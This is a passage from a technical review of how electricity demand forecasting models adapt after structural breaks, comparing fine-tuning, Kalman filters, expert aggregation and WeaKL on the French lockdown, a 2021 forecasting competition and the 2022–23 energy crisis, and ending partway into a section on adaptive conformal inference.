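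Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning is worth doing. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 95 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They conclude that fine-tuning is generally beneficial, and state in the abstract that it consistently improves accuracy. The table gives the probabilistic forecast error relative to that of a simple seasonal forecast, so lower is better.

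| Model and training | Small datasets | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos 2, zero-shot | 0.423 | 0.364 | 0.310 |
| Chronos 2, full fine-tuning | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.322 |
| Chronos 2, LoRA | 0.477 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| TTM-R3, zero-shot | 0.494 | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| TTM-R3, full fine-tuning | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| TTM-R3, LoRA | 0.531 | 0.398 | 0.352 |

The results are less favourable to fine-tuning than the abstract suggests. For Chronos 2, which has 120 million weights, LoRA reduced the error by 2 to 3% on medium and large datasets but raised it by 13% on small ones, where full fine-tuning raised it by 36%. Full fine-tuning barely changed the error of TTM-R3, a much smaller model. On energy data, the zero-shot Chronos 2 had the lowest probabilistic error at every horizon, although LoRA trained on a fifth of the data had a lower MAPE. Laglil and colleagues used the same settings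 for every dataset, including up to 4,000 gradient steps, and say that this may explain some of the increases in error.

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, reach a more negative conclusion from 30 datasets. With all the training data, LoRA improved on the best zero-shot model on 16 datasets, but the median gain was 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on eleven. The worst cases were short series, with errors up to 52% higher. Full fine-tuning beat the zero-shot models on nine datasets and sometimes failed badly. On a short series of hospital data, one model's error rose from 1.2 times that of a naive forecast to more than 20 times. They advise against fine-tuning on seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations.

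The smallest study, *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to household electricity use. It forecasts the daily consumption of one home from two years of data. A fine-tuned TimesFM, with 500 million weights, had an MAE of 4.49, compared with 4.28 for a network of fewer than 50,000 weights trained from scratch. TimesFM had a zero-shot error of 4.63 for the same length of history and horizon, while another foundation model, TiRex, had 3.78. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the fine-tuning.

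Differences in series length explain most of the disagreement among the three studies. Fine-tuning a large model improves forecasts by a few per cent at best on long series and often makes them worse on short ones. Post-break series are always short at first. Eight weeks of lockdown contain 2,688 half-hours but only 56 days and eight Mondays. Xie and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning for severe shifts when there is enough data, and lighter methods such as LoRA for mild shifts. Neither recommendation covers a lockdown, which is a severe shift with little data.

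None of the three studies tests fine-tuning after a dated break, and Jerome and Simon's design makes the question hard to answer. They trained on the first 60% of each series and tested on the last 20%. The models could see the 20% in between as recent history but never trained on it. A forecaster after a break would instead train on the latest days, because only those come from the new regime. Jerome and Simon also removed a long run of zeros from the pandemic period in their ride-sharing series. This was a sensible repair of the data, but it removed the only obvious trace of a lockdown.

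The best available evidence on a real break comes from the TabICL runs on French demand described earlier, which changed the model's context but not its weights. Fine-tuning would have to produce better forecasts than those daily reruns to justify the risk of damaging the model.

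## How the methods compared on electricity demand

Three studies each compared several of these methods on electricity demand. One, on the French lockdown of spring 2020, is the source of many of the numbers in the earlier sections. Another describes the winning entry in an early 2021 forecasting competition on IEEE DataPort, a data platform of the engineers' association IEEE. The most recent includes a test on the French energy crisis in the winter of 2022–23.

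| | Lockdown | Competition | Energy crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | France, every half-hour | Undisclosed place averaging 1.1 GW, every hour | France, every half-hour |
| Test period | 16 March to 7 June 2020 | 18 January to 16 February 2021 | 1 September 2022 to 28 February 2023 |
| Start of the break | First day of the test | Ten months before the test | During the test |
| Age of the latest known load | One day | 16 to 40 hours | One day |
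| Weather inputs | Observed temperature | Forecasts | Météo-France temperature data |
| Error measure | MAPE, RMSE | MAE | MAPE, RMSE |

Comparing errors across the tests would be misleading, even as percentages, because some periods are easier to forecast than others. For the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude trained an autoregression, which uses only past loads, on data up to the end of 2019. It had an MAE of 27.0 MW in the first two months of 2020, before the pandemic affected the load. A year later, its MAE was 14.6 MW, even though it had not been updated and the pandemic was under way.

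### The French lockdown

Obst and colleagues ran all their methods over the same twelve weeks and split the period after 15 April, because behaviour changed abruptly in the first month and then stabilised. The unadapted additive model had a MAPE of 4.83% in the first part and 3.12% in the second.

| Method | MAPE, first month | RMSE, first month | MAPE, 16 April to 7 June | RMSE, 16 April to 7 June |
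|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static filter | 4.81% | 2,923 MW | 2.85% | 1,588 MW |
| Exponentially weighted least squares | 3.94% | 2,521 MW | 1.97% | 1,029 MW |
| Dynamic filter | 3.66% | 2,351 MW | 1.89% | 1,002 MW |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.78% | 1,917 MW | 1.80% | 938 MW |
| Static filter with break covariance | 2.79% | 1,954 MW | 1.59% | 855 MW |
| Dynamic filter with break covariance | 2.73% | 1,902 MW | 1.62% | 854 MW |

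The four filters differ in whether $Q$ is positive on ordinary days, which makes the coefficients dynamic, and in whether there is a break covariance on 16 March. Adding the break covariance lowered the first month's MAPE by 2.02 points for the static filter and 0.93 points for the dynamic one. Making $Q$ positive lowered it by 1.15 points without a break covariance but only 0.06 points with one. The break covariance therefore mattered more than the choice between static and dynamic coefficients, and with it that choice made almost no difference over these twelve weeks.

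The static filter kept up after the reopening on 11 May, which is surprising because in the example with one coefficient it corrects only about 2% of each new error eight weeks after the break. But the French filter has to estimate ten coefficients from the new data. On an average day, a filter with $p$ uncertain coefficients can correct up to about $p/(k+p)$ of the error $k$ days after the break, which is 15% for ten coefficients and 56 days. The lagged loads also carry part of any recovery into the forecast.

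Fine-tuning was as good as the filters with a break covariance in the first month and about 0.2 points worse afterwards. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where fine-tuning with a fixed number of gradient steps stops making better use of the data as they accumulate. De Vilmarest's thesis chapter on the lockdown follows the published journal version and reports the same forecast errors, but adds two significance tests. In the first month, the difference between the dynamic filter with a break covariance and the model fine-tuned from the Italian-adjusted coefficients is not clear in either test (p-values of 0.12 and 0.06). Afterwards, the filter is better at the 1% level in both tests.

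Before the lockdown, the unadapted model's MAPE was 1.39%. The dynamic filter with a break covariance removed about 60% of the increase in MAPE during the first month of lockdown and nearly 90% afterwards. Obst and colleagues chose the filter's break date in hindsight, placing it one day before the stay-at-home order took effect.

### The forecast that treated every day as a Saturday

Expert aggregation avoids having to pick one of these methods by taking a weighted average of several forecasts, called experts. Obst and colleagues combined twelve. The old model run as if every day were a Saturday was the worst of all, with a MAPE of 6.09% in the first month and 8.40% in the later period.

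They set the weights with a slightly different version of MELO's rule. Let $\ell_s$ be the squared error on day $s$, $\hat y_s$ the combined forecast and $\hat y_{s,j}$ the forecast of expert $j$. The rule computes

$$R_{t,j}=\sum_{s<t}\big(\ell_s(\hat y_s)-\ell_s(\hat y_{s,j})\big),\qquad \eta_{t,j}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{s<t}\big(\ell_s(\hat y_s)-\ell_s(\hat y_{s,j})\big)^2},$$

and gives expert $j$ a weight proportional to $\eta_{t,j}\max(R_{t,j},0)$. The first quantity measures how much the expert has beaten the combined forecast so far. The second is a learning rate, which shrinks if the expert's advantage varies a lot. An expert that gains 100 points in a single day gets about a tenth of the weight of one that gains 10 points on each of ten days.

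Six of the twelve experts joined on 16 March, each with a weight of 1/12: the two filters with a break covariance, the fine-tuned model, the two forecasts that used Italian data, and the Saturday forecast. The six older experts shared the other half of the weight in proportion to their previous weights. On the first day, the filters with a break covariance gave the same forecasts as those without, and the fine-tuned model had no new data, so only the Saturday forecast and the two that used Italian data could reflect the lockdown. Together these three had a quarter of the weight.

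| Aggregation | MAPE, first month | RMSE, first month | MAPE, 16 April to 7 June | RMSE, 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Saturday forecast | 3.01% | 2,014 MW | 1.44% | 745 MW |
| With the Saturday forecast | 2.54% | 1,636 MW | 1.49% | 766 MW |

Without the Saturday forecast, the aggregation was less accurate than the best single filter in the first month. At the start of the lockdown, nearly all the other experts' forecasts were too high, and so was their average. The Saturday forecast was too low, so including it widened the range that the average could reach. For example, if demand is 50 GW, a filter forecasts 52 GW and the Saturday forecast is 46 GW, then giving the Saturday forecast a weight of one third brings the average to 50 GW.

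How bad can an expert be and still help? Let $a$ be the RMSE of a good forecast, $b$ that of a poor one and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, measured without subtracting the averages. With a weight $w$ on the poor forecast, the mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2a^2+w^2b^2+2w(1-w)\rho ab .$$

Giving the Saturday forecast a small positive weight $w$ in a combination with the best filter lowers the RMSE whenever the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is below $a/b$, the ratio of the filter's RMSE to the Saturday forecast's. These were 1,902 MW and 3,970 MW, so the correlation had to be below 0.48. If the errors had been uncorrelated, a weight of 19% would have lowered the RMSE to about 1,715 MW. The two forecasts tended to miss in opposite directions, so the correlation was probably negative and the possible gain larger.

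After mid-April, the adapted experts had lost most of their bias, so the Saturday forecast was no longer needed to offset it. Including it then raised the MAPE by 0.05 points, a tenth of the reduction it had given in the first month. The increase was small because an expert that does worse than the combined forecast soon loses all its weight.

In the later period, both tests find that the aggregation's advantage over every single method is statistically significant. In the first month, they disagree on the comparison with the best filter, with one p-value of 0.44 and the other below 0.01. In the thesis, de Vilmarest nevertheless describes the advantage as significant and says that the two tests agree. The advantage was probably real, but 31 days of data are too few to establish it firmly, particularly since errors at neighbouring half-hours are correlated. In slides from July 2021, Goude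 describes choosing experts as a trade-off between the quality of each forecast and the diversity of the set.

### The competition of 2021

The competition tested forecasters under more realistic conditions. On each of 30 days, they had to forecast the next day's 24 hourly loads from data up to 8 a.m., and the organisers released new data only after receiving the forecasts. The rules banned external data and the forecasters did not know which place the load came from, so they could not use news, mobility data or lockdown indices.

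De Vilmarest and Goude first corrected the weather inputs. The organisers' temperature forecasts had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.00°C in 2020, worse than the 2.11°C from reusing the latest known temperature at the same hour. A regression on recent forecast errors reduced the error to 1.69°C. They then trained an autoregression, a linear regression, an additive model and a small neural network on data up to the end of 2019 and adapted each in several ways. They also corrected every forecast with an autoregression on its errors over the latest 24 hours. The table gives the MAE in megawatts over the 30 days.

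| Adaptation | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Static filter | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Static filter with break covariance | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic filter | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Dynamic filter with break covariance | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| VIKING | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
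| Large constant $Q$ | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The first row already includes some adaptation, because the correction from the latest 24 hours responds to recent errors. This correction reduced the neural network's MAE by 57%, so the MAE would have been about 39 MW without it.

The static filter with a break covariance, nearly the best method in the French lockdown, was the worst here for three of the four models. For the additive model, its MAE was 28.4 MW, compared with 17.0 for the static filter without a break covariance and 22.7 for no adaptation. De Vilmarest and Goude do not explain this result, but it is probably due to the age of the break, which they placed on 1 March 2020, 323 days before the test. A static filter weights all days since the break equally, so a day of the first lockdown counts as much as the most recent day. Those days also included very little of the coldest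 season, so the filter had to forecast January and February with coefficients estimated mostly from spring, summer and autumn. Without the break covariance, the filter still used data from three earlier winters.

The dynamic filter avoided this problem because it kept adjusting. Adding a break covariance made it slightly more accurate for every model except the autoregression. But the large constant $Q$ and VIKING were clearly more accurate for the linear regression and the additive model. The large $Q$ and VIKING differed by at most 0.3 MW, which is too little to rank them over 30 days. The linear regression with the large $Q$ gave the best single forecast, although it had been the least accurate of the four models before adaptation. Retraining a random forest every day gave an MAE of 15.0 MW.

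Aggregating the forecasts from all 28 combinations of model and adaptation gave an MAE of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single combination. The difference is small, but nobody could have known in advance which combination would be best. The aggregate was more accurate even though it included some poor forecasts, one with an MAE of 35.4 MW.

#### Changes by hand

The winning entry was more complicated than this, with 72 candidate forecasts. De Vilmarest and Goude selected from them greedily, starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the forecast that most reduced the aggregation's error in the month before the competition. The error fell sharply with the first few additions and rose slowly once the set became large.

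The first selection had 18 members, several of them poor or deliberately biased. It included the additive model with the static filter and a break covariance, an additive model that treated every day as a Saturday, and three high quantiles of the neural network's forecast, the highest being the 99th percentile.

During the 30 days, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing this strategy:

- On 1 February they averaged the aggregation with two other forecasts, and removed one of these two days later because it made the results worse.
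- On 5 February they lowered the forecast by up to about 3.8%, because their model had been too high on that date in each of the three previous years.
- On 8 February they dropped the aggregation for a day and used only the linear regression with the large $Q$, which had been the best forecast of the previous week and seemed especially good on Mondays.
- They removed another ingredient on 10 February and brought it back for 14 February, a Sunday, because it seemed to do well on Sundays.

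Their MAE was 10.84 MW. It would have been 10.51 MW if they had left the first strategy unchanged, even though that strategy included two forecasts with a programming error, which they discovered a week later. They conclude that they should have trusted the aggregation. The difference is only 3%, and over 30 days some of it may be luck. But they based most of the changes on a forecast's results over a few weeks, sometimes for only one day of the week, which gives three or four observations of each hour. The aggregation already uses the same recent errors, along with a longer record.

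This is weak evidence against human judgement in general, because the rules removed the information that forecasters usually have and models lack, such as the announcement of a lockdown. That left the forecasters with only the past data, which the algorithm also had.

### The energy crisis of 2022–23

French electricity demand was about 10% below its historical trend in the winter of 2022–23, after prices reached a record at the end of the summer. No government order marked the start of this break, so there was no obvious date at which to add a break covariance. In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested the new WeaKL (weak kernel learner) method on a benchmark that already included the additive model of Obst and colleagues, the filters and VIKING.

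The online version of WeaKL starts from an additive model with fitted curves $\hat g_j$, freezes them, and forecasts

$$\hat y_t=h_0(t)+\sum_j\big(1+h_j(t)\big)\,\hat g_j(x_{j,t}).$$

If every $h_j$ is zero, this is the old model. As in the filter with frozen effects, each curve gets one multiplier that can change over time. The two methods differ in how the multipliers may move. In the Kalman filter they take a random step every day. In WeaKL, each $h_j$ is a smooth function of time, a sum of waves with coefficients $\theta_{j,k}$, and the method minimises the mean squared error plus the penalty

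$$\sum_j\lambda_j\sum_{k=-m}^{m}\big(1+k^{2s}\big)|\theta_{j,k}|^2 .$$

Faster waves have a larger $k$. With $s=2$, a common choice, the penalty on a wave with $k=10$ is about 5,000 times that on a wave of the same size with $k=1$. A multiplier can therefore change quickly only if the data strongly support the change. A large penalty $\lambda_j$ acts like a small entry of $Q$ and holds the multiplier of curve $j$ near 1. The penalty also pulls the multiplier back towards the old model, whereas nothing pulls a random walk back to where it started.

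For given penalties, WeaKL finds the best coefficients exactly by solving one system of linear equations, while VIKING approximates its solution in several rounds. Using WeaKL, Doumèche and colleagues tried 9,200 sets of penalties over two years of data in under two minutes on one graphics processor. VIKING took more than 45 minutes to try the same number of settings on ten ordinary processors.

Doumèche and colleagues chose the penalties by minimising the error between 1 April and 1 June 2020. Forecasters normally tune a model on the months just before the test, but they wanted a tuning period with a structural break in it, like the test period. They then trained the multipliers on data from July 2020 onwards and updated them as new data arrived. The tuning period began two weeks after the lockdown started, so it covers the later weeks and the reopening but not the sudden fall in demand.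 This may have suited the energy crisis well, since that break developed over several weeks.

| Method | MAPE, all days | RMSE, all days | MAPE, without holidays | RMSE, without holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, unadapted | 3.5% | 2.3 GW | 2.6% | 1.70 GW |
| Static filter | 3.1% | 2.1 GW | 2.20% | 1.43 GW |
| Dynamic filter | 1.9% | 1.4 GW | 1.58% | 1.10 GW |
| VIKING | 1.8% | 1.5 GW | 1.33% | 0.98 GW |
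| Aggregation | 1.8% | 1.4 GW | 1.36% | 0.96 GW |
| WeaKL, unadapted | 3.0% | 1.95 GW | 2.32% | 1.55 GW |
| Online WeaKL | 1.5% | 1.14 GW | 1.17% | 0.87 GW |

The last two columns leave out holidays and the days next to them. As in the lockdown, the static filter adapted far too slowly, and the dynamic filter reduced the error by much more. With those days excluded, VIKING's RMSE was 11% lower than the dynamic filter's, but it lost this advantage when they were included. The difference between the two on all days is within the standard error of about 0.1 GW. If it is real, one explanation is that VIKING sometimes speeds up its updates on a holiday, as it would after a change of regime, when it should ignore the day.

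The online WeaKL had the lowest error in every column, 9 to 19% below the best of the other methods. Part of this advantage comes from its starting model, since without adaptation and excluding holidays, WeaKL's RMSE was already 9% lower than the additive model's. Adaptation then reduced WeaKL's RMSE by 44%, while VIKING's RMSE was 42% lower than the additive model's, so WeaKL's new way of updating the multipliers may be only slightly better than VIKING's. Tuning on the lockdown may also have helped WeaKL, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the method's.

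Doumèche and colleagues also applied WeaKL to the competition data. It had an MAE of 10.5 MW with the winners' inputs and effects, and 9.9 MW with inputs and penalties that the researchers chose themselves, compared with 10.9 MW for the winners and 11.8 MW for the runner-up. Their table gives these errors in gigawatts, but the load averages 1.1 GW, so the unit must be megawatts. By resampling the test days, they found a probability above 90% that the better version of WeaKL outperforms the winning model. However, they ran WeaKL years after the competition, when the outcomes were public. The winners would also have had an MAE of 10.51 MW without their manual changes, so the version of WeaKL with their inputs and effects was no better.

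### Choosing a method in advance

To remove most of the difference in difficulty between tests, the table gives each method's error as a percentage of the unadapted additive model's error in the same test. The error is the MAPE for the French tests, including holidays, and the MAE for the competition.

| Method | Lockdown, first month | Lockdown, later | Competition | Energy crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
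| Static filter | 100 | 91 | 75 | 89 |
| Static filter with break covariance | 58 | 51 | 125 | – |
| Dynamic filter | 76 | 61 | 67 | 54 |
| Dynamic filter with break covariance | 57 | 52 | 63 | – |
| Large constant $Q$ | – | – | 55 | – |
| VIKING | – | – | 56 | 51 |

Choosing the static filter with a break covariance in June 2020, based on the lockdown results, would have given worse forecasts the following winter than no adaptation at all. The dynamic filter with a break covariance had almost the same error in the lockdown and none of this risk. The twelve weeks of lockdown data were too short to show this difference. The reason to prefer the dynamic filter came from the model, because a filter with $Q=0$ must eventually stop adapting.

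The plain dynamic filter was better than the unadapted model in every column, but never the best. In the lockdown and the competition, its $Q$ came from calm years. The large constant $Q$ did better in the competition, but it came from 2020 data, which a forecaster in February 2020 did not have. VIKING does not require this choice of $Q$, and it came close to the best setting in the competition. However, none of the three tests ran VIKING in the first weeks of a lockdown. The comparison with MELO did, but its results for that period were inconclusive.

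Aggregation makes the choice of method less important. Its error was lower than that of the best single method in the later lockdown period and in the competition, and about the same as VIKING's in the energy crisis. It failed only in the first month of the lockdown, when the pool had no forecast that was too low. The forecaster still has to choose the pool, and the most important choice in March 2020 was to add a forecast that looked useless by its own error. Obst and colleagues added it because they saw that weekday demand had come to resemble Saturday demand. Nobody could have learned that from pre-lockdown data, though someone watching Italy might have noticed it a week early.

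The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Yannig Goude of EDF co-authored all three studies, and each study reports good results for a method it introduces or extends. The competition was the only test with an outside judge and with forecasts submitted before the outcomes were known. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* notes that only the first of the three French lockdowns changed demand strongly, so there are also few breaks to test on.

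The WeaKL study is the only one of the three in which the forecasters tuned a method on one break and tested it on another. The settings still worked, although the two breaks differed in cause, speed and season. That is encouraging for a utility that has kept its data from 2020, but it is a single case, and Doumèche and colleagues already knew about the break in the winter of 2022–23 when they chose the tuning period.

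## What adaptation cannot recover

Obst and colleagues write that their methods brought accuracy close to its level before the pandemic. That is fair for the later weeks of the French lockdown, when their expert aggregation had a MAPE of 1.49%, compared with 1.28% before the pandemic. In the first month its MAPE was 2.54%, about twice the pre-pandemic level, and no other method they tried did better.

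The claim that an adapted model returns to its normal accuracy rests on four premises:

1. Outcomes arrive soon after the forecasts.
2. Rescaling the old effects can reproduce the new behaviour.
3. The new data contain information about every coefficient.
4. The new regime lasts longer than it takes to learn.

### Outcomes that arrive late

No method that learns from outcomes can improve a forecast issued before the first post-break outcome arrives. In the 2021 competition, the latest known load was 16 to 40 hours older than the load being forecast. Suppose a break happens at midnight between Sunday and Monday. Monday's forecast was issued on Sunday morning. Tuesday's is issued at 8 a.m. on Monday, when the forecaster has seen eight hours of the new regime, most of them at night. If each hour of the day has its own model, the models for the later hours get their first post-break observation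 in time for Wednesday's forecast. De Vilmarest and Goude shorten this wait with a correction based on the latest 24 hours of errors. For the 8 a.m. load, the newest usable observation is then 25 hours old instead of 48.

In the earlier example with one coefficient, a drop of $2\sigma$ and a break covariance of 1, the filter adds $9\sigma^2$ to the squared error over the first 30 forecasts if each outcome arrives before the next day's forecast. It adds $13\sigma^2$ if outcomes arrive a day later, $21\sigma^2$ with a four-day horizon and $33\sigma^2$ with a week's horizon, because each extra day adds another forecast that misses the full drop. Delay adds more error if demand is still falling, as it was in late March 2020. If the level falls by 0.5 GW a day, a forecast based on the load two days earlier is always 1 GW too high, and one based on the load a week earlier is 3.5 GW too high.

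*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports the same pattern for neural networks. The accuracy gap between updates that wait for the outcomes and updates that use them before they exist grows with the horizon. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) makes the delay a setting in the code of four test-time adaptation methods, TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA. Letting simple correctors update too early inflated their apparent gains by up to 110%. With realistic delays, the largest significant gain of any method over the unadapted network was half a per cent on four of the five datasets. On one of these four, a series of electricity transformer readings, every adapter that differed significantly from the unadapted network at longer delays was worse.

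Delayed feedback also weakens expert aggregation. Fentazi and colleagues ran six filters with different forgetting factors alongside the unadapted forecast. On the transformer data, always using the forecast with the lowest past error gave a mean squared error of 2.75, compared with 1.29 for the unadapted forecast, because the rule kept using a filter for up to 24 steps after it had started to fail. The median of the seven forecasts needs no feedback, and its error was 1.17. In a lockdown, though, the median will be too high if six of the forecasts are too high, even if the seventh is good.

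On the first day, only information that does not depend on outcomes can help. The Italian data were one source, and the text of announcements is another. In *ElecLoad*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast load from past loads, weather and descriptions of events. For days with several relevant events on PJM, a large US grid, leaving out the descriptions raised the total absolute error from 3.69% to 4.63% of the load. On days without events, the version without descriptions was slightly better (2.41% against 2.63%). On two power systems left out of training, the model ranked second to fourth among 15 methods. The training data contained similar events, but a first lockdown has no earlier example in any training data, so the text would indicate the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

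### Shapes that no multiplier can produce

Obst and colleagues acknowledge that multipliers on frozen curves may not be enough for some new kinds of behaviour. Suppose heating demand used to rise by 2 GW for every degree below 15°C, but people now spend the day at home and start heating at 17°C. Below 15°C, demand is 4 GW higher than on the old curve. A filter updated only on such days raises the intercept by 4 GW and fits them exactly. On the first day at 20°C nobody heats, so the forecast is 4 GW too high. If the filter then lowers the intercept, the forecast will be too low on the next cold day. No pair of values for the intercept and the multiplier fits both kinds of day.

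The daily profile can cause the same problem. The French model avoids it by using a separate filter for every half-hour, but the British model of de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues covers the whole day at once, with the time of day as an input. For example, a daily curve might be 8 GW below average at night, 2 GW below in the afternoon and 10 GW above in the evening. After the break, night and afternoon are both 5 GW below average, which is roughly how the French profile changed. The best multiplier for the old curve is 0.89, which leaves the forecast 2.1 GW too low at night and 3.2 GW too high in the afternoon. More days of data do not reduce these errors.

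It is hard to tell how much accuracy the filter lost to this limitation in France. Fine-tuning can change the coefficient for each day of the week separately, which the filter can't, yet the best filter was about as accurate as fine-tuning in the first month. Either the frozen shapes reduced accuracy only a little over those weeks, or fine-tuning lost as much accuracy in other ways.

### Conditions the new data do not cover

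Let the load before a break be

$$50+2\,(15-T)\ \text{GW}$$

at a temperature of $T$ degrees. Every day since the break has been at 12 degrees, and the load on these days has fallen from 56 to 53 GW. An intercept of 47 with the old slope of 2 fits this exactly, since $47+2\times3=53$. So does the old intercept of 50 with a slope of 1. At 2 degrees the old model forecast 76 GW. The version with the lower intercept now forecasts 73 GW and the one with the lower slope forecasts 63.

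Any intercept $a$ and slope $b$ with $a+3b=53$ fit the data, and the forecast at 2 degrees is $53+10b$. More days at 12 degrees make the estimate of $a+3b$ more precise but provide no information about $b$, so they do not improve the forecast at 2 degrees.

A Kalman filter still produces a single forecast, but that forecast depends on how the forecaster set up the filter. With the inputs 1 and $15-T$ and a break covariance of 1 for both coefficients, the filter divides the correction in proportion to the inputs, 1 to 3. The intercept falls to 49.7 and the slope to 1.1, so the forecast at 2 degrees is 64 GW. If the forecaster first subtracts the average of each effect, as Obst and colleagues do, and the training data also average 12 degrees, the heating input is zero on every new day. The whole correction then goes to the intercept, and the forecast is 73 GW. Both set-ups look reasonable,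 and no observation so far favours either.

Outside knowledge can help. If offices have closed but homes are as warm as before, the slope has probably changed less than the intercept, so the forecaster can put the break covariance on the intercept alone. Data from a colder region under the same rules would be better evidence.

The effect of the time of year is harder to recover because, as Obst and colleagues note, a model needs at least a whole year to learn it. Their test period after the break covers twelve weeks in spring, so a multiplier learned then would also scale the August holidays and the Christmas dip. The static filter that did worse than no adaptation in the winter competition probably failed in this way.

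Exponential forgetting makes this worse, for the same reason as with bank holidays. In the temperature example, no new day can reduce the uncertainty about how the change divides between intercept and slope, and a forgetting factor of 0.95 inflates that variance 22-fold in 60 days, which engineers call covariance wind-up. On the first cold day, the filter converts nearly all of the forecast error, including noise, into a change in slope. Fentazi and colleagues prevented wind-up by capping the total variance. Without the cap, their correctors failed on the two datasets with hundreds of series. On the smaller datasets, the cap raised the mean squared error by at most 2.8%.

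### Regimes that end

France's reopening on 11 May 2020 was a second break for any model that had adapted to the lockdown. A filter that had done so would then forecast too little demand, with a larger error the more closely it had adapted.

The table uses the static filter with one coefficient and a break covariance of 1 on the right date. The level drops by $2\sigma$ and later returns exactly to its old value. The figures are the squared error in excess of the noise over 30 days, in units of $\sigma^2$.

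| Length of the regime | No adaptation | Adapt, then relearn the old level | Adapt, then restore the old coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| 7 days | 28 | 28 | 7 |
| 20 days | 80 | 34 | 8 |

For a regime shorter than a week, this filter does more harm than good unless the forecaster intervenes when the regime ends. Adding a second break covariance on that day reduces the 34 in the last row to about 15. Restoring a saved copy of the old coefficient reduces it further, provided that people go back to their old habits.

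Restoring the old coefficients outright is risky if some of the change persists, as home working did. Keeping the unadapted model as one expert in an aggregation is safer, because its weight rises only if its forecasts are good again. A forecaster can also restore the old coefficients and add a small break covariance to allow for any permanent change.

Later lockdowns had different effects, so the coefficients of March 2020 would have been wrong in November. The change in coefficients from the first lockdown can still help. If $d$ is the vector of differences between the lockdown coefficients and the old ones, and the break covariance at the start of the next lockdown is set to $q\,dd^\top$, the filter then has to estimate only one number, the strength of the new lockdown. One or two days of data can give a usable estimate. This fails if the new rules close different things, for example restaurants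 but not schools.

### Forecast intervals after a break

A grid operator also needs to know how wrong a forecast may be, so that it can decide how much reserve capacity to hold. De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues report that Great Britain aims to hold enough reserve for all but four hours a year.

In normal times, an interval of $\pm1.645\sigma$ around the forecast contains 90% of outcomes if the errors follow a normal distribution. When the level shifts by $2.5\sigma$, roughly the size of the French break, the same interval contains only 20%. The Kalman filter's own intervals do not correct this, because their width depends on the forecast variance, which, like the gain, does not respond to the size of past errors. Without a break covariance, the interval is as wide on the second day of a lockdown as on any other day.

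A break covariance widens the forecast interval. In the example with one coefficient, the forecast variance rises from about 1 to 2 on the first day after the break, then falls to 1.5 on the second day and 1.33 on the third. If demand drops by $2\sigma$, the 90% interval has a 63% chance of containing the outcome on the first day, 81% on the second and 86% on the third. Without the break covariance, the first-day chance would be 36%. The intervals narrow at this rate even if demand is still falling and the errors stay large.

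The forecast intervals also depend on the assumed size of the jump. In the temperature example with raw inputs and a noise of 1 GW, the 90% interval for a day at 2 degrees runs from 58.5 to 69.5 GW. If only the intercept has changed, the true figure is about 73 GW, which is above the interval.

#### Learning the quantiles

One remedy is to learn the spread of the errors from recent data. De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues model each quantile of the filter's errors with a regression and update it daily by gradient descent. In the simplest case, the estimated quantile of level $q$ is the point forecast plus a single number $b$. After each outcome, $b$ rises by $\alpha q$ if the outcome was above the estimate and falls by $\alpha(1-q)$ if it was below, where $\alpha$ is the step size. These changes cancel on average when a share $q$ of outcomes falls below the estimate.

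A miss moves the quantile by the same amount whether it was 10 MW or 10 GW, so adapting with a single step size can be far too slow after a break. With $\alpha=0.1\sigma$, lowering the 5% quantile by $2.5\sigma$ takes nearly four weeks of consecutive misses. The study therefore runs many step sizes in parallel and combines them by expert aggregation.

The score in the table is the average error across all quantiles, scaled by the error of always forecasting the mean load, so lower is better.

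| Method | Britain, 2020 | Britain, 2021 | US cities, 2020 | US cities, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Dynamic filter, normal distribution | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Dynamic filter, fixed quantile regressions | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Unadapted forecast, adaptive quantiles | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Dynamic filter, adaptive quantiles | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

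In the US cities, the adapted forecasts scored much worse when their quantiles came from regressions fitted before the pandemic than when they came from a plain normal distribution. Adapting the point forecast is not enough if the model of its errors is still fitted to data from before the break. These scores are yearly averages, so they don't show how accurate the quantiles were in the first weeks of lockdown.

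In more recent French work by De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, the variance depends on temperature, holidays and the filter's uncertainty, but the coefficients of the variance model still don't change after training. The paper leaves updating them to future work. Modelling the variance this way reduced the loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and 11% at the 99% quantile, but by only about 1% on average over all quantiles.

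#### What adaptive conformal inference guarantees

Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors without assuming a distribution. For a target miss rate of 10%, it makes the interval wide enough to have contained about 90% of the errors in a calibration set. This works if new errors resemble old ones, which a break prevents. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès therefore introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It replaces the fixed target $\alpha$ by a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every outcome:

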